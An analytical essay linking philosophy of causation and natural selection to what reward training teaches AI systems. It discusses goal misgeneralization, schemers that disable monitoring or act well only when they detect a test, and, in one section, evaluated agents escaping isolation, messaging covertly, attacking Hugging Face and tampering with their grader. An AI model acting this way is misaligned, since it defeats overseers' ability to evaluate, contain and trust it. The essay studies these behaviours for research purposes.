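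In reward training, these replies can establish which events earn reward, but not everything the system learns. An engineer can read the reward code, much as one can ask a breeder what he is selecting for, or she can stage the events separately and see which one earns reward. But knowing what a breeder wanted doesn't tell us every trait the animals acquired. *What Darwin Got Wrong* mentions the floppy ears, curly tails and piebald coats that turned up in animals bred for wool, milk or muscle.

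The objection partly applies here, in a different form. A training algorithm works only from the situations that arise in training. If a lamp-seeking policy and a dock-seeking policy act alike in all of them, they earn equal rewards, and an algorithm that copied policies according to their scores would, on average, leave their proportions unchanged. When training produces one policy and not the other, part of the explanation must therefore be something other than the rewards, perhaps the starting weights or how easily a network of that design learns to detect lamps.

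### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) deliberately produced this situation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. A program generated the levels, so the agent could not succeed by memorizing a route. In training, the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agent on levels where the coin lay at a random reachable spot. The agent still dodged the hazards, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that outside its training conditions the system keeps its abilities but pursues something other than what earned the reward.

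The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin. But running right was also a cause of the reward, because it was how the agent got to the coin in the training levels. In that respect it isn't quite like the green colour of the balls, which had no effect. We can therefore say that there was selection for reaching the coin, if we mean the event that triggered the reward, or for running right, if we mean the disposition that brought the agent there. Anyone making a claim about what the reward favoured should specify which of these they mean. Neither claim would have enabled anyone to predict what the agent would do when running right no longer led to the coin.

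The researchers next trained a series of agents with the coin placed at random in some fraction of the training levels. Two per cent was enough to improve the results greatly, and higher fractions helped more. The reward rule was the same throughout, at 10 points for the coin. So the training levels made a difference to the learned goal while the reward rule stayed fixed, and someone who credits "the reward" with an agent's coin-seeking has left out part of the cause. (This doesn't show that the reward rule made no difference. To test that, one has to change the rule and retrain.)

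Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent that could not see the coin would run into it by accident. Their agent trained only with coins at the far right missed the coin somewhat less often than such an agent would. It may have had a weak attraction to coins alongside a strong tendency to go right, but small advantages like this can have simpler explanations. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, suggests that a 3.63 per cent overperformance by its own conventionally trained agent could come merely from skill at avoiding monsters, lava and places where agents get stuck.

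*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and again found that agents headed for the end of the level, but that agents trained with coins scattered over only the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect coins placed anywhere. Apparently the training levels need not closely resemble the test levels, as long as they break the link between the coin and the end wall. In the 2023 paper, the coin stayed at the far right throughout training, over 100,000 levels and 200 million time steps, but a second agent, which used an algorithm called ACE, continued learning in the test levels without any reward information. That agent learned to go for the coin. Because it differed from the standard agent in both its algorithm and its experience of the new levels, the comparison doesn't show which of the two was responsible.

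Other experiments by Langosco and colleagues show how unpredictable the learned goal can be. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, although nothing in the reward favoured colour over shape. In another maze, opening a chest earned reward and used up a key, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were now useless. Collecting keys, the substitute goal, was a means to the rewarded goal of opening chests, and keys had been scarce in training.

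### Whether trained systems want reward

In CoinRun, the rival goals were features of the game. For a language model that has read about machine learning, the reward itself might be another candidate. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, against assuming that reinforcement learning produces systems that want reward. He starts from the update rule, in which reward only scales a change to the weights. The change strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. If the robot reached its dock by attending to the lamp, the update strengthens attention to the lamp. The robot may never have thought about reward, in which case the update has no such thought to strengthen. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes this as the view that reward "chisels" patterns of thought into the system,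 each suited to particular contexts.

The CoinRun network has an "actor" that chooses moves and a "critic" that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate serves as the benchmark r̄ in the update rule. If anything in the network represents expected reward, it is the critic. Langosco and colleagues put the trained agent in levels whose end wall it could walk through. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, where the coin had always been. The actor reached the wall 114 times and each time went through it and kept moving right, so the critic's estimates were not guiding its moves.

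Turner's argument shows that wanting reward doesn't follow from the training method alone, but a trained system could still pursue reward. The update strengthens whatever led to high-scoring actions, which could include a plan to score highly. A language model doesn't need to discover the idea of reward during training, because its pretraining documents discuss it. And some programs choose each move by searching for the one with the highest predicted reward, so they pursue predicted reward by design. Whether a particular system wants reward is an empirical question, and recent observers are more concerned about the answer. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, judges that the misbehaviour of current systems is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly looks like an effort to do well in training and evaluations.

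Alex Mallen, also of Redwood Research, argues in his January 2026 post *Fitness-Seekers* that training performance can't decide the question, because three families of motivation would all produce the behaviour training favours most. An agent that writes software, for example, might earn reward for passing tests and for a rating from a second network. A "fitness-seeker" wants the reward, or wants to keep influencing what the system does once it is in use. A "schemer" wants something that influence would later make possible, such as control over computers for a project of its own, and scores well to gain the influence. A "kludge" is a collection of more ordinary motivations, perhaps to make tests pass and to please the user, that together produce the best-scoring behaviour. All three would cheat on the tests if cheating earned more reward.

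Systems from Mallen's different families would behave differently later. Given access to its own monitoring software, a schemer might disable it if it expected to get away with it. A kludge would have no particular reason to do so, and would go on flattering users whether or not its responses were scored. It therefore matters which kind of system training has produced, and a high training score is weak evidence for any one of them. These families are ideal cases, though, and Mallen offers them as central examples without claiming that they cover everything. Real training stops well short of the best possible score, so a system whose motivations score slightly worse can survive, and its small departures from the ideal may reveal what those motivations are.

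### Tests and their errors

The obvious test is to create a situation in which the candidate goals call for different actions. The permeable wall was such a test, since an agent that wanted to be at the wall would have stopped there or come back. For the software agent, an engineer could announce that nobody will score a particular task and see whether the cheating stops. A fitness-seeker would then have less reason to cheat, whereas an agent with a habit of making tests pass by any means should keep cheating. This method works only if the agent believes the announcement. A schemer that suspects a test has reason to imitate whichever motive the engineer hopes to find, so good behavior is weaker evidence when the system can recognize a test.

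An engineer can also examine the network's internals to test whether an agent steers by the coin. She first trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the coin's position from the network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the agent may not use it. To test whether it does, she sets the activity to the pattern it would have if the coin were on the left, leaves the picture on the screen unchanged, and watches where the agent goes. If it turns left, that pattern helps to steer it. She should also make random edits of the same size, because a large enough disturbance might turn the agent for reasons unrelated to the coin. A negative result is harder to interpret, since the network may hold the same information in a second place that she didn't edit.

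Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's output on 950 images from various stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The output rose sharply at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. This is good evidence about what the critic responds to, but it would have been misleading about the actor, whose goal turned out to be moving right rather than reaching the wall at the end. Measuring one part of a network may not reveal the goal that guides its behaviour.

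All such tests make errors, and these have a predictable effect on causal claims. Let *s* be the share of robots with the dock goal that a test correctly identifies, and *t* the share of robots without the goal that it correctly clears. If the true shares of robots with the goal under two reward rules are p₁ and p₀, the difference that the test reports will be, on average,

(s + t − 1)(p₁ − p₀)

Suppose 30 per cent of robots trained under one reward rule have the goal, compared with 90 per cent under another, and a test correctly classifies robots with and without the goal nine times in ten. The measured shares will be 34 and 82 per cent, a difference of 48 points instead of 60. This kind of error is tolerable because it makes an effect look smaller. Error rates that depend on the reward rule are a much worse problem. If robots trained under one rule happen to learn to behave well whenever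 they detect a test, the measured difference could be large even when the rules produce the same goals.

Finding *s* and *t* requires systems whose goals are already known. Langosco and colleagues had such systems because they constructed the behaviour themselves, in a small grid world. Their method compares how probable a recorded path would be if the system were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if the system were following an arbitrary rule for turning positions into moves. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old location was pursuing a goal, and about 0.07 for a policy that had memorized one path and got lost when it started elsewhere. Both classifications were correct, but a few constructed cases can't establish an error rate, and the researchers say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

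The number of trials also matters, as does whether they come from one training run or several. That agent's 114 passages through the wall included no exceptions, so its true rate of exceptions is probably below about 3 per cent. The 89 per cent preference for the yellow gem comes from 102 trials, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 81 to 94 per cent. These ranges apply only to the agents tested. Another network trained in the same way from a different random start might have learned something else, and only more training runs can show how often that happens. Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour in their experiments was consistent across several such runs.

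### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) summarizes the investigators' findings. OpenAI had given each of roughly 1,200 agents a cybersecurity task in its own isolated environment. The agents discovered that they could all reach one internal store of software packages, and they used it as a message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in the intrusion. An independent investigation concluded that much of the agents' activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. It also recorded refusals, restraint, and help that brought the helpers no benefit.

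There is thus a detailed record of what the agents did and some evidence of their goals. Their interest in the grader fits Mallen's fitness-seekers, but it also fits a kludge that included a habit of probing whatever checks the work, or a schemer with its own reasons to learn how graders operate. The 700 cannot be treated as independent observations of the same motive, because the agents were writing to one another and a few may have drawn in the rest. As Brennan and colleagues note, the observations do not establish how the agents acquired their behaviour. The interest in graders may have come from rewards in training, from pretraining, or from the task and messages during the evaluation. To separate these possibilities, someone would have to put other versions of the model through the same evaluation, including one from before reward training, and run some of the agents without a message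 board.

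## Deciding what to hold fixed

Anyone who compares two versions of a model, or the moths in two woods, has to decide what to hold fixed between them. A wrong choice can hide a real effect or create a false one. The choice also matters to the dispute about natural selection. Some statisticalists have argued that selection does nothing beyond what happens to individual organisms, and Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober replied in *Epiphenomenalism—the Do's and the Don'ts* (2007) that this argument holds the wrong things fixed. An epiphenomenon is an effect that does not itself cause the outcome in question.

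### Weismann's mice

The nineteenth-century biologist August Weismann tested whether parents pass on changes to their bodies by cutting the tails off newborn mice and examining their offspring's tails, which were no shorter. Comparing naturally long-tailed and short-tailed parents would not have answered his question, because a mouse's inherited material is a common cause of its own tail length and its offspring's. Cutting off a tail does not change the inherited material.

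Shapiro and Sober take this experiment as their model. To find out whether X causes Y, one should change X, hold the common causes of X and Y fixed, and see whether Y changes. The steps through which X might affect Y should remain free to change. If the wound had released a substance that altered the mouse's eggs or sperm, an experimenter who kept those cells in their original state would have missed the effect.

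The supervenience base of X, the lower-level facts that determine it, must also be free to change. The arrangement of a tail's cells determines its length, so Weismann could not have shortened a tail while leaving every cell in place. This is not a flaw in his experiment. He found that shortening the parent's tail did not shorten the offspring's, but tails may still have other effects, such as helping a mouse balance.

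What Shapiro and Sober call the "master argument for epiphenomenalism" breaks the rule about bases. According to this argument, a higher-level property does nothing, because its base has effects of its own and the property seems to add nothing to them. Testing whether the property adds anything would require comparing a case that has both the base and the property with a case that has only the base. The second case is impossible because the base determines whether the property is present.

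They accuse Denis Walsh of this mistake in a paper from 2000, where, on their reading, he demanded that selection contribute something beyond the causes of individual births and deaths. If two woods have the same moths on the same trunks, and their birds are alike in every respect, including which moths they would catch under any conditions, then selection cannot favour pale moths in one wood and not in the other. No experiment can therefore change selection while holding its base fixed, and selection's failure to pass such a test is not evidence that it isn't a cause. A fair test would change selection together with its base, and hold fixed outside influences such as immigration.

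Some philosophers still think the master argument relies on a sound principle. Baltimore (2010), in *Defending the Piggyback Principle against Shapiro and Sober’s Empirical Approach*, defends this principle: a property distinct from its base causes nothing if it adds no causal power to that base.

### Gravity and arithmetic

In *Selection and Causation*, Matthen and Ariew reply to Shapiro and Sober that an experiment that changes the moths' camouflage varies the base, so it can show only that the base is a cause. To show that selection is also a cause, they argue, one would have to vary selection while holding the heritable differences in success fixed. Shapiro and Sober consider this demand unfair because nobody could meet it. Matthen and Ariew think the reason nobody could meet it matters, and they compare selection with gravity.

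Newton's law gives the force between two bodies as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The masses and the distance determine the force, so gravity has a base as well. Yet we can coherently suppose that G was half as large. With the same masses, the force would be half as strong, and a dropped stone would take about 1.4 times as long to land. No one can make this change, but we can work out what would follow from it because the link between mass and force is a law of nature that might have been different.

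Matthen and Ariew find nothing comparable for selection. In the earlier example of four robot policies, the two with the dock goal leave six of the eight copies, so the goal's share must rise from 50 to 75 per cent. This follows from arithmetic, not a law of nature, so we cannot suppose the same numbers of copies and an unchanged share. Matthen and Ariew therefore argue that we cannot, even in imagination, remove selection while keeping heritable differences in success. They take interventionism to require that one can change a cause separately from the effect's other causes, so they conclude that selection is not a cause of evolution. Ariew, Rice and Rohwer (2015), in *Autonomous Statistical Explanations and Natural Selection*, describe this as an a priori argument, in that no experiment that holds other factors fixed could show whether selection is a cause or an epiphenomenon.

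The argument is convincing only if "success" means the number of copies a policy actually leaves, because the new share then follows from counting the copies. But success can also mean a *tendency* to leave copies, and then arithmetic no longer guarantees the result. The two policies with the goal may each tend to leave three copies, and a disk failure may destroy four of the six. The goal's share would then be two copies out of four, still 50 per cent. Since the tendency and the result are distinct, it makes sense to ask whether one caused the other.

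A very tight link between selection and its base is also a poor reason to think selection does nothing. If selection is the heritable difference in tendencies, it causes whatever that difference causes. If it is the resulting change in the population, as Matthen and Ariew define it, it is an effect of that difference. Neither definition makes selection a separate factor that has no effects.

### Explaining without citing causes

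Ariew and colleagues defend statisticalism without relying on the argument from arithmetic. They separate the claim that selection does not cause evolution from the claim that modern evolutionary theory explains by citing a statistical model rather than causes, and they defend only the second. That claim could be true even if selection is a cause, so an experiment like Weismann's, which tests what causes what, could not refute it.

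Ariew and colleagues' main example is Francis Galton's work on human height in the 1870s. Very tall parents tend to have children closer to the average, but the spread of heights in the population stays about the same across generations. Galton assumed that heights follow a bell-shaped curve and deduced that the next generation's curve would have the same mean and spread. He did not have to trace the causes of anyone's height. Following the philosopher Ian Hacking, they call this explanation "autonomous" because it proceeds by deduction from a statistical model.

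However, the deduction may rely on more than the bell curve. Suppose that heights have a standard deviation of 6 centimetres (a variance of 36) and that children are on average half as far from the mean as their parents. The parents' differences then contribute 0.25 × 36 = 9 to the variance among the children. The rest comes from how widely children scatter around the height expected from their parents. The total stays at 36 if this scatter has a variance of 27, but if its variance is only 16, the total falls to 25 and the population becomes more uniform. Galton's result therefore needs a premise about how parents transmit variation. Ariew and colleagues regard such premises as statistical facts, but a causalist can still ask what determines the size of the scatter and how someone could change it.

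Their other example, which they take from Woodward, is a gas that expands at a constant temperature. Nobody could follow every molecule. Anyone who did would still miss the fact that countless other sets of paths would have led to the same final pressure. For one mole of an ideal gas, physicists can use the equation

P dV + V dP = R dT

in which P is pressure, V volume, T temperature and R a constant. This leaves out the individual molecules, as Ariew and colleagues point out. But it also implies what would happen if someone heated the gas in a sealed, rigid container: dV would be zero, so the pressure would rise by (R/V) dT. An explanation can ignore the small-scale causes and still contain information about interventions.

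### An argument against higher-level causes

The philosopher Baumgartner argues in *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism* that Shapiro and Sober cannot rely on interventionism as Woodward defined it in his 2003 book, because Woodward's definitions lead to the conclusion that Shapiro and Sober reject. To see why, let M be a decision to raise an arm, P the brain process on which the decision supervenes, and A the arm's movement, which is a physical effect of P.

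1. M causes A only if an intervention on M is possible, and such an intervention must be independent of every cause of A that acts by a route bypassing M.
2. M supervenes on P but is not identical with it. M therefore cannot change unless P changes, and neither causes the other.
3. P causes A.
4. By 2 and 3, P acts on A by a route that bypasses M.
5. By 1 and 4, an intervention on M would have to be independent of P.
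6. By 2, no change in M can be independent of P.
7. Therefore M does not cause A.

Leaving P out of the diagram would not help, because Woodward's definition requires an intervention to be independent of all such causes, including unlisted ones.

The same reasoning applies to other higher-level causes. A reward rule supervenes on electrical states in a computer, and these states help to change the electrical states that store the network's weights. If the argument is sound, the reward rule itself has no effect on those stored weights. Anyone who uses it against selection must therefore give up a good deal else. (It covers only lower-level effects. Baumgartner notes that a decision might still cause another mental state, so long as the brain process does not count as a cause of that state too.)

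Baumgartner thinks that the argument is valid but its conclusion is false, so at least one premise must be rejected. One option is to reject premise 2 and identify M with P. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim proposes this for properties definable by their causal role, although he doubts that conscious sensations are among them. Another option is to apply Woodward's test only where the required interventions are possible. This blocks the argument but leaves open whether decisions ever cause arms to move.

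### Woodward's revised definition

Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, a paper published in final form in 2015, blames such arguments on mistaken assumptions about what to hold fixed. His solution is to make an exception for supervenience in the definition of an intervention. As Baumgartner, in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, sets it out, the intervention I must still be the only thing that sets X, but the conditions on side routes and correlation become looser:

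1. Every causal route from I to Y goes through X *or through a variable related to X by supervenience or definition*.
2. I is statistically independent of every cause of Y that does not lie on one of these permitted routes.

The words in italics are new. When testing X, the experimenter also need not hold fixed the supervenience base of X or of Y, but she must still hold fixed anything with an ordinary causal or correlational relation to them. The brain process may now change along with the decision, and if the arm's movement changes as a result, the decision is a cause. In *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, Woodward (2022) again rejects the demand that an intervention on a higher-level variable leave its lower-level basis unchanged.

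Medical researchers cannot vary whether patients take a drug while holding fixed the chemicals that make up the drug, and no one concludes from this that the drug is ineffective. By the same standard, an engineer who replaces a reward rule can legitimately also change the stored code and electrical states that make up the rule.

Total cholesterol is another example in this debate. It is the sum of low-density cholesterol, which promotes heart disease, and high-density cholesterol, which prevents it. Trying to change the total while holding both parts fixed makes no sense. But raising the total by a given amount is harmful if the increase is low-density cholesterol and beneficial if it is high-density, so total cholesterol has no single effect on heart disease.

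"More selection pressure" is ambiguous in the same way. An engineer might copy only the best tenth of her policies instead of the best half, run more rounds of copying, or increase the points for docking. Each change could affect the dock goal differently, so a claim about selection pressure is incomplete without a description of how the pressure changes.

Causalists who adopt the revision can count selection as a cause, but every experiment on selection will also be an experiment on its base, so none can show that selection contributes anything of its own. Baumgartner also doubts that examples like cholesterol can support irreducible higher-level causes, since total cholesterol is nothing more than its two parts.

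Statisticalists can reject the revision and insist on holding the base fixed. They would then have to explain why the same demand doesn't rule out drugs and reward rules as causes. If they accept the revision, they need another reason to deny that selection is a cause, such as a definition of selection as the change in the population rather than the process that produces it.

### The choices in a training experiment

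An engineer who asks whether a reward rule affects a learned goal can put these rules into practice as follows.

| Factor | Hold fixed? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Yes | The goal may already be present, so both rules should start from copies of one base model. |
| Pretraining data | Yes | The data shape the starting weights and may supply the goal. |
| Prompts and training environments | Yes | They can affect the goal independently of the reward rule. |
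| Compute | Yes, in a unit chosen beforehand | Longer training may strengthen or weaken a goal. |
| Random seeds | Yes, as a distribution | Chance can lead identical setups to different goals. |
| Behaviour sampled during training | No, unless the question concerns one path | The reward rule changes the behaviour from which the policy then learns. |
| Updates to the weights | No, unless the question concerns one path | The reward rule acts on the goal through them. |
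| Code and electrical states that make up the reward rule | No | They are the rule's supervenience base. |
| Final weights | No | They belong to the supervenience base of the learned goal. |

A seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator, which may determine the order of the tasks and which actions the policy tries. Two runs with the same seed but different reward rules soon diverge, because once the rules produce different updates, the policies act differently and the same random numbers lead them into different situations. The engineer should therefore run each rule with many seeds, either drawn in the same way or taken from the same list, and compare the shares of robots that acquire the goal under each rule.

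Researchers also have to make a decision about compute, the amount of calculation used in training. If robots finish their trips sooner under one rule, they will make more trips in an hour. Holding the hours fixed counts this extra practice as part of the rule's effect, whereas holding the number of trips fixed leaves it out. Both comparisons are legitimate, and the choice depends on which effect the researchers want to measure.

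Suppose that 90 per cent of robots acquire the dock goal with a docking reward and 30 per cent acquire it without one. To be especially careful, an engineer records every weight update from the first group and applies the same updates, in the same order, to the same starting weights in the second. The two groups end up with identical networks, and the effect of 60 percentage points disappears. The reward rule did have an effect, but it could act only through the weight updates, which she has made the same in both groups.

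Holding an intermediate step fixed makes sense if she wants to know *how* the reward rule works. She might train both groups on the same recorded trips and score them by different rules. The rules could then change the training updates but not the robots' experience. If 55 per cent of the robots acquired the goal with the docking reward and 30 per cent without it, the reward's effect on those trips would be 25 percentage points. The remaining 35 points would have depended on the robots' freedom to drive differently, perhaps because the rewarded robots visited the dock more often and so had more docking to learn from. A different set of recorded trips might give a different split.

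She cannot get the same information by letting all the robots train freely and then comparing only those that docked on at least half of their trips. Few robots without the docking reward would dock that often, and those that did might have been unusually lucky, for instance because many of their early trips began near the dock. She would then be comparing ordinary robots that had the docking reward with exceptional robots that didn't.

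Letting a common cause vary can produce the opposite error, making a reward appear to cause a goal when it doesn't. Suppose a company looks back at 200 training runs, half of them with a docking reward. Whenever it planned to sell a robot with a dock, one team usually added the reward and another usually pretrained the network on recordings of docking robots. The recordings were therefore used in 90 of the 100 runs with the reward, but in only 10 of the 100 runs without it. Suppose also that, with or without the reward, 80 per cent of networks pretrained on the recordings acquire the dock goal and 20 per cent of the others do. The goal will then appear in 74 of the runs with the reward (72 with the recordings and 2 without) and in 26 of the runs without the reward (8 and 18). The reward will appear to make the goal 48 percentage points more common, even though it has no effect.

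Baumgartner uses a diagram with the same structure to show that a common cause can still confound the result when it is left off the list of variables. Woodward's exception for supervenience does not justify leaving out the recordings, because they are a separate cause of the goal rather than part of the reward rule.

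## Checking that the parts of training can be changed separately

An engineer who replaces a reward rule wants the rest of the training program to work as before. The update algorithm should still use the same formula to turn rewards into weight changes, and the simulator should still put the robots in the same buildings. If installing the new rule also changed the formula, she could not tell which change produced a new goal. She is relying on modularity, the condition that it is possible to change one causal mechanism without changing the others.

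In *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, Hausman and Woodward (1999) connected this idea with the causal Markov condition, which many methods of causal inference assume. Under this condition, once we know a variable's direct causes, nothing except its effects can help us predict it any better. For example, someone who knows the atmospheric pressure learns nothing more about the coming storm from the barometer. Hausman and Woodward used modularity as a premise to argue that anyone who thinks causes can be used to manipulate their effects is already committed to the causal Markov condition.

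### Formulas and values

A block sliding down a ramp, an example from Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, shows what has to stay the same. Gravity pulls the block down the ramp and friction resists, so its acceleration is

a = g sin φ − μ g cos φ

where g is the acceleration of free fall, φ is the angle of the ramp and μ measures how strongly the surfaces grip. If the angle is 30 degrees and μ is 0.2, the acceleration is about 3.2 metres per second squared. Greasing the ramp might lower μ to 0.1, and the acceleration would then be about 4.1. Only the friction term needs recalculating, because grease has no effect on gravity. Tilting the ramp changes both forces, but each still follows its own formula. Modularity concerns the formulas, and it allows any number of values to change together.

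Woodward requires only that such separate changes be possible in principle. If every change to one supposed part of a mechanism also changes how the other parts behave, he takes this as a sign that we have divided the mechanism wrongly.

A weaker requirement, which Woodward calls independent fixability, concerns only the values of variables. An intervention must be able to set each variable to any of its possible values, whatever values the other variables have, without violating a definition, a law of mathematics or a relation of part to whole. Four rewards and their average fail this test, because nobody could change the average without changing at least one of the rewards.

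Variables can pass this test even if the mechanisms connecting them are not modular. Suppose a second network rates a policy's answers and shares some of the policy's weights. Any answer could in principle receive any rating, so the answer and the rating are independently fixable. But every update to the policy also changes how the second network rates answers.

### Cartwright's toaster

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2001) argues in *Modularity* that not all causal systems are modular. In a modular system, every effect has a cause of its own, which can vary without affecting anything else. Her main example is a toaster whose lever, when released, both moves the rack of toast and breaks a circuit. The rack is bolted to the lever, so in a working toaster it has to go where the lever goes. The lever plainly moves the rack, yet no further cause moves the rack alone. Cartwright adds that if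 modularity were a condition on causation, it would apparently be impossible to build a bomb that nobody could defuse.

Daniel Hausman's defence is that the lever is only part of the cause. The rack also depends on the bolts, which someone could remove without affecting the circuit. Cartwright replies that the bolts are part of the reason the toaster has the causal laws it has, not one of the causes at work inside it. In her view, the only law relating levers to toast racks is about toasters of this design, which always have the bolts.

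Hausman's defence shows that the lever's two effects are separable. If we removed the bolts and held the rack still, the lever would still break the circuit, so its effect on the circuit doesn't depend on the rack moving. But Cartwright seems right that we can know the lever moves the rack without dismantling the toaster.

The argument for the causal Markov condition has also been disputed. Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, conceded that Cartwright had exposed gaps in the argument, and they then rebuilt it. Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, answered that the new proof was invalid too, and that its premise was not really the claim that causes can be used to manipulate their effects. *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition* (2006) agrees that the argument is invalid, and says that a reformulated version of modularity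 would repair it but would probably teach us little. Experimenters don't need to settle this dispute, because they need to know only whether the particular system they are studying is modular, which they can check.

Researchers can also learn a good deal when a system isn't modular. Cartwright points out that doctors testing a drug give the control group a dummy pill, so that patients' hopes are raised equally in both groups, rather than searching for a way to deliver the drug without raising hopes. In her linear model, changing X by one unit changes Y by c + A, where c is the effect of X itself and A is the effect of the same manipulation by other routes. A modular system guarantees a manipulation for which A is zero, but researchers can work out c as long as they know A.

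Suppose the engineer can't install a docking reward without also rewriting the robots' instructions. After both changes, the share of robots with the dock goal rises from 30 to 90 per cent. She then trains a third group with the new instructions and the old reward rule, and 42 per cent of them acquire the goal. The instructions account for 12 of the 60 percentage points, which leaves 48 for the reward. This split assumes that the effect of each change doesn't depend on the other. If the reward's effect does depend on the instructions, 48 points is still its effect under the new instructions, but its effect under the old ones may be different.

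### Individuals or populations?

Philosophers of biology have used modularity to decide whether the causes of evolution belong to individuals or to populations. In Otsuka's models, every variable describes an individual's genes, trait or number of offspring. He concluded that the causes of evolutionary change are properties of individuals. The philosopher Brian McLoone objected in 2018 that selection requires variation, and that no individual varies by itself. In a population of identical clones, each clone's heart helps it reproduce, but there is no selection for hearts because no clone lacks one.

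Bourrat (2019), in *Evolution is About Populations, But Its Causes are About Individuals*, mostly agrees with Otsuka. He points out that evidence for any causal claim involves variation. A botanist who wants to show that larger leaves make a plant grow faster needs plants with leaves of different sizes, but no one concludes that the cause is a property of the whole set of plants. A cause and its effect also don't have to be on the same level, since one more grain of sand can make a heap collapse. Population size can affect the result even though a mutation happens in an individual. A mutation in one member of a population of 10 changes the population's composition ten times as much as it would in a population of 100.

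Bourrat does correct Otsuka on one point. Otsuka described changing β, the coefficient that measures how strongly a trait affects reproductive success. Bourrat replies that β is a fixed parameter of the model and that interventions apply to variables, such as an individual's trait. To show how one individual contributes, he rewrites the change in the average trait as

Δz̄ = (β / n w̄) Σᵢ yᵢ, with yᵢ = (zᵢ − z̄)²

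where n is the number of individuals, w̄ is their average number of offspring, and yᵢ is the squared distance between individual i's trait and the average. He calls y an individual-level variable because each individual has its own value.

This choice of variable is awkward because we cannot fix the values of y independently. Of the four robot policies in the earlier example, two have the dock goal and two lack it, so the average is 0.5 and each policy has a y of 0.25. If the engineer gives the goal to a third policy, the average rises to 0.75. Three policies now have a y of about 0.06 and the fourth has about 0.56, although she edited only one of them. Bourrat's case is stronger if we take the individual's trait z as the cause, since the engineer can change z in one policy at a time.

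He also accepts that some causes of evolution are population-level causes, and his test is whether β stays the same when we physically change one individual's trait. Suppose organisms have heights from 1 to 10, and each leaves as many offspring as it has units of height. If we make one organism a unit taller, it leaves one more offspring and β is still 1, so the intervention is modular and the cause lies in the individual.

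In frequency-dependent selection, an individual's success depends on how common its trait is. If birds learn to hunt moths of whichever colour is most common, repainting one moth slightly changes the danger to all the others. Repainting it then changes β, and Bourrat thinks it reasonable to speak of a population-level cause. He requires the influence to pass between individuals, so the link between a single bird's height and weight doesn't qualify, even though they can't be changed separately either.

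Adding coefficients for the effect of each moth on every other moth would make such a model modular again. Bourrat accepts that this could describe the population accurately, but he thinks a moth's fitness isn't really a property of that moth alone if we need to know the colours of the rest to work out the effect of repainting it. Such dependence comes in degrees, so the level of a cause has to be settled case by case. Bourrat had already argued in *Natural Selection and Drift as Individual-Level Causes of Evolution* (2018) that individual-level causes better explain the fruit-fly experiment with small and large founding groups. In a small group, a fly's chromosome is less likely to have a counterpart of the other form with similar genes around it, so the effects of those surrounding genes are less likely to cancel out.

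### A graph of the training loop

Engineers write most of a training program themselves, which makes its modularity easier to check than a moth population's. Let θₜ be the weights at step t, sₜ the situation, aₜ the action, rₜ the reward and R the reward rule. One turn of the loop contains three mechanisms:

- Policy: θₜ, sₜ → aₜ
- Scoring: R, sₜ, aₜ → rₜ
- Update: θₜ, sₜ, aₜ, rₜ → θₜ₊₁

The next training step starts from the updated weights, θₜ₊₁. The graph has no separate arrow for the learned goal, because the final weights determine what the goal is rather than cause it. To test the graph, the engineer changes one mechanism at a time and checks that the other two stay the same.

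| What she changes | What should stay the same |
|---|---|
| The policy, by loading different weights | The reward for each recorded action, and the formula for the update |
| The scoring, by replacing the reward rule | The probabilities that the old weights give to each action, and the update that follows from a given action and reward |
| The update, by changing the step size | The reward for each recorded action, and the probabilities that the old weights give to each action |

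The rating network that shares weights with the policy would fail the check in the first row, because loading different policy weights would change its ratings of recorded answers. The engineer could add an arrow from θₜ to the reward, or make the scoring separate again by rating all answers with a frozen copy of the rating network.

A training program can be modular even if the network it trains is not. The trained policy may resemble Cartwright's toaster, because the same weights govern both how a robot docks and how it brakes at doorways. An edit that improves its docking may therefore also change its braking.

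A new reward rule affects later behaviour through the weights. The rule changes r₁, which changes θ₂, which changes a₂. This is not interference between the scoring and the policy, because given the same weights and situation, the policy chooses each action with the same probability under either rule. But a system that knows about its training may respond to that knowledge directly, which adds an arrow from the reward rule to the action without passing through the reward.

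### Scoring answers against one another

Some methods for training language models have the policy write several answers to one question and then score each answer relative to the group. The number that multiplies each answer's update is not the reward but a standardized advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

where rᵢ is the answer's reward, r̄ is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation. Suppose a group of four answers earns rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the advantages are about 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. Now suppose the engineer raises the second reward to 1. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages become 1, 1, −1 and −1. The first answer's advantage has fallen and the last two answers will be discouraged more strongly, although nobody touched their rewards.

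The scoring formula is the same before and after, so this does not violate modularity in Hausman and Woodward's sense. The correct graph, which is modular, has an arrow from every reward to every advantage, not just from each answer's reward to its own advantage.

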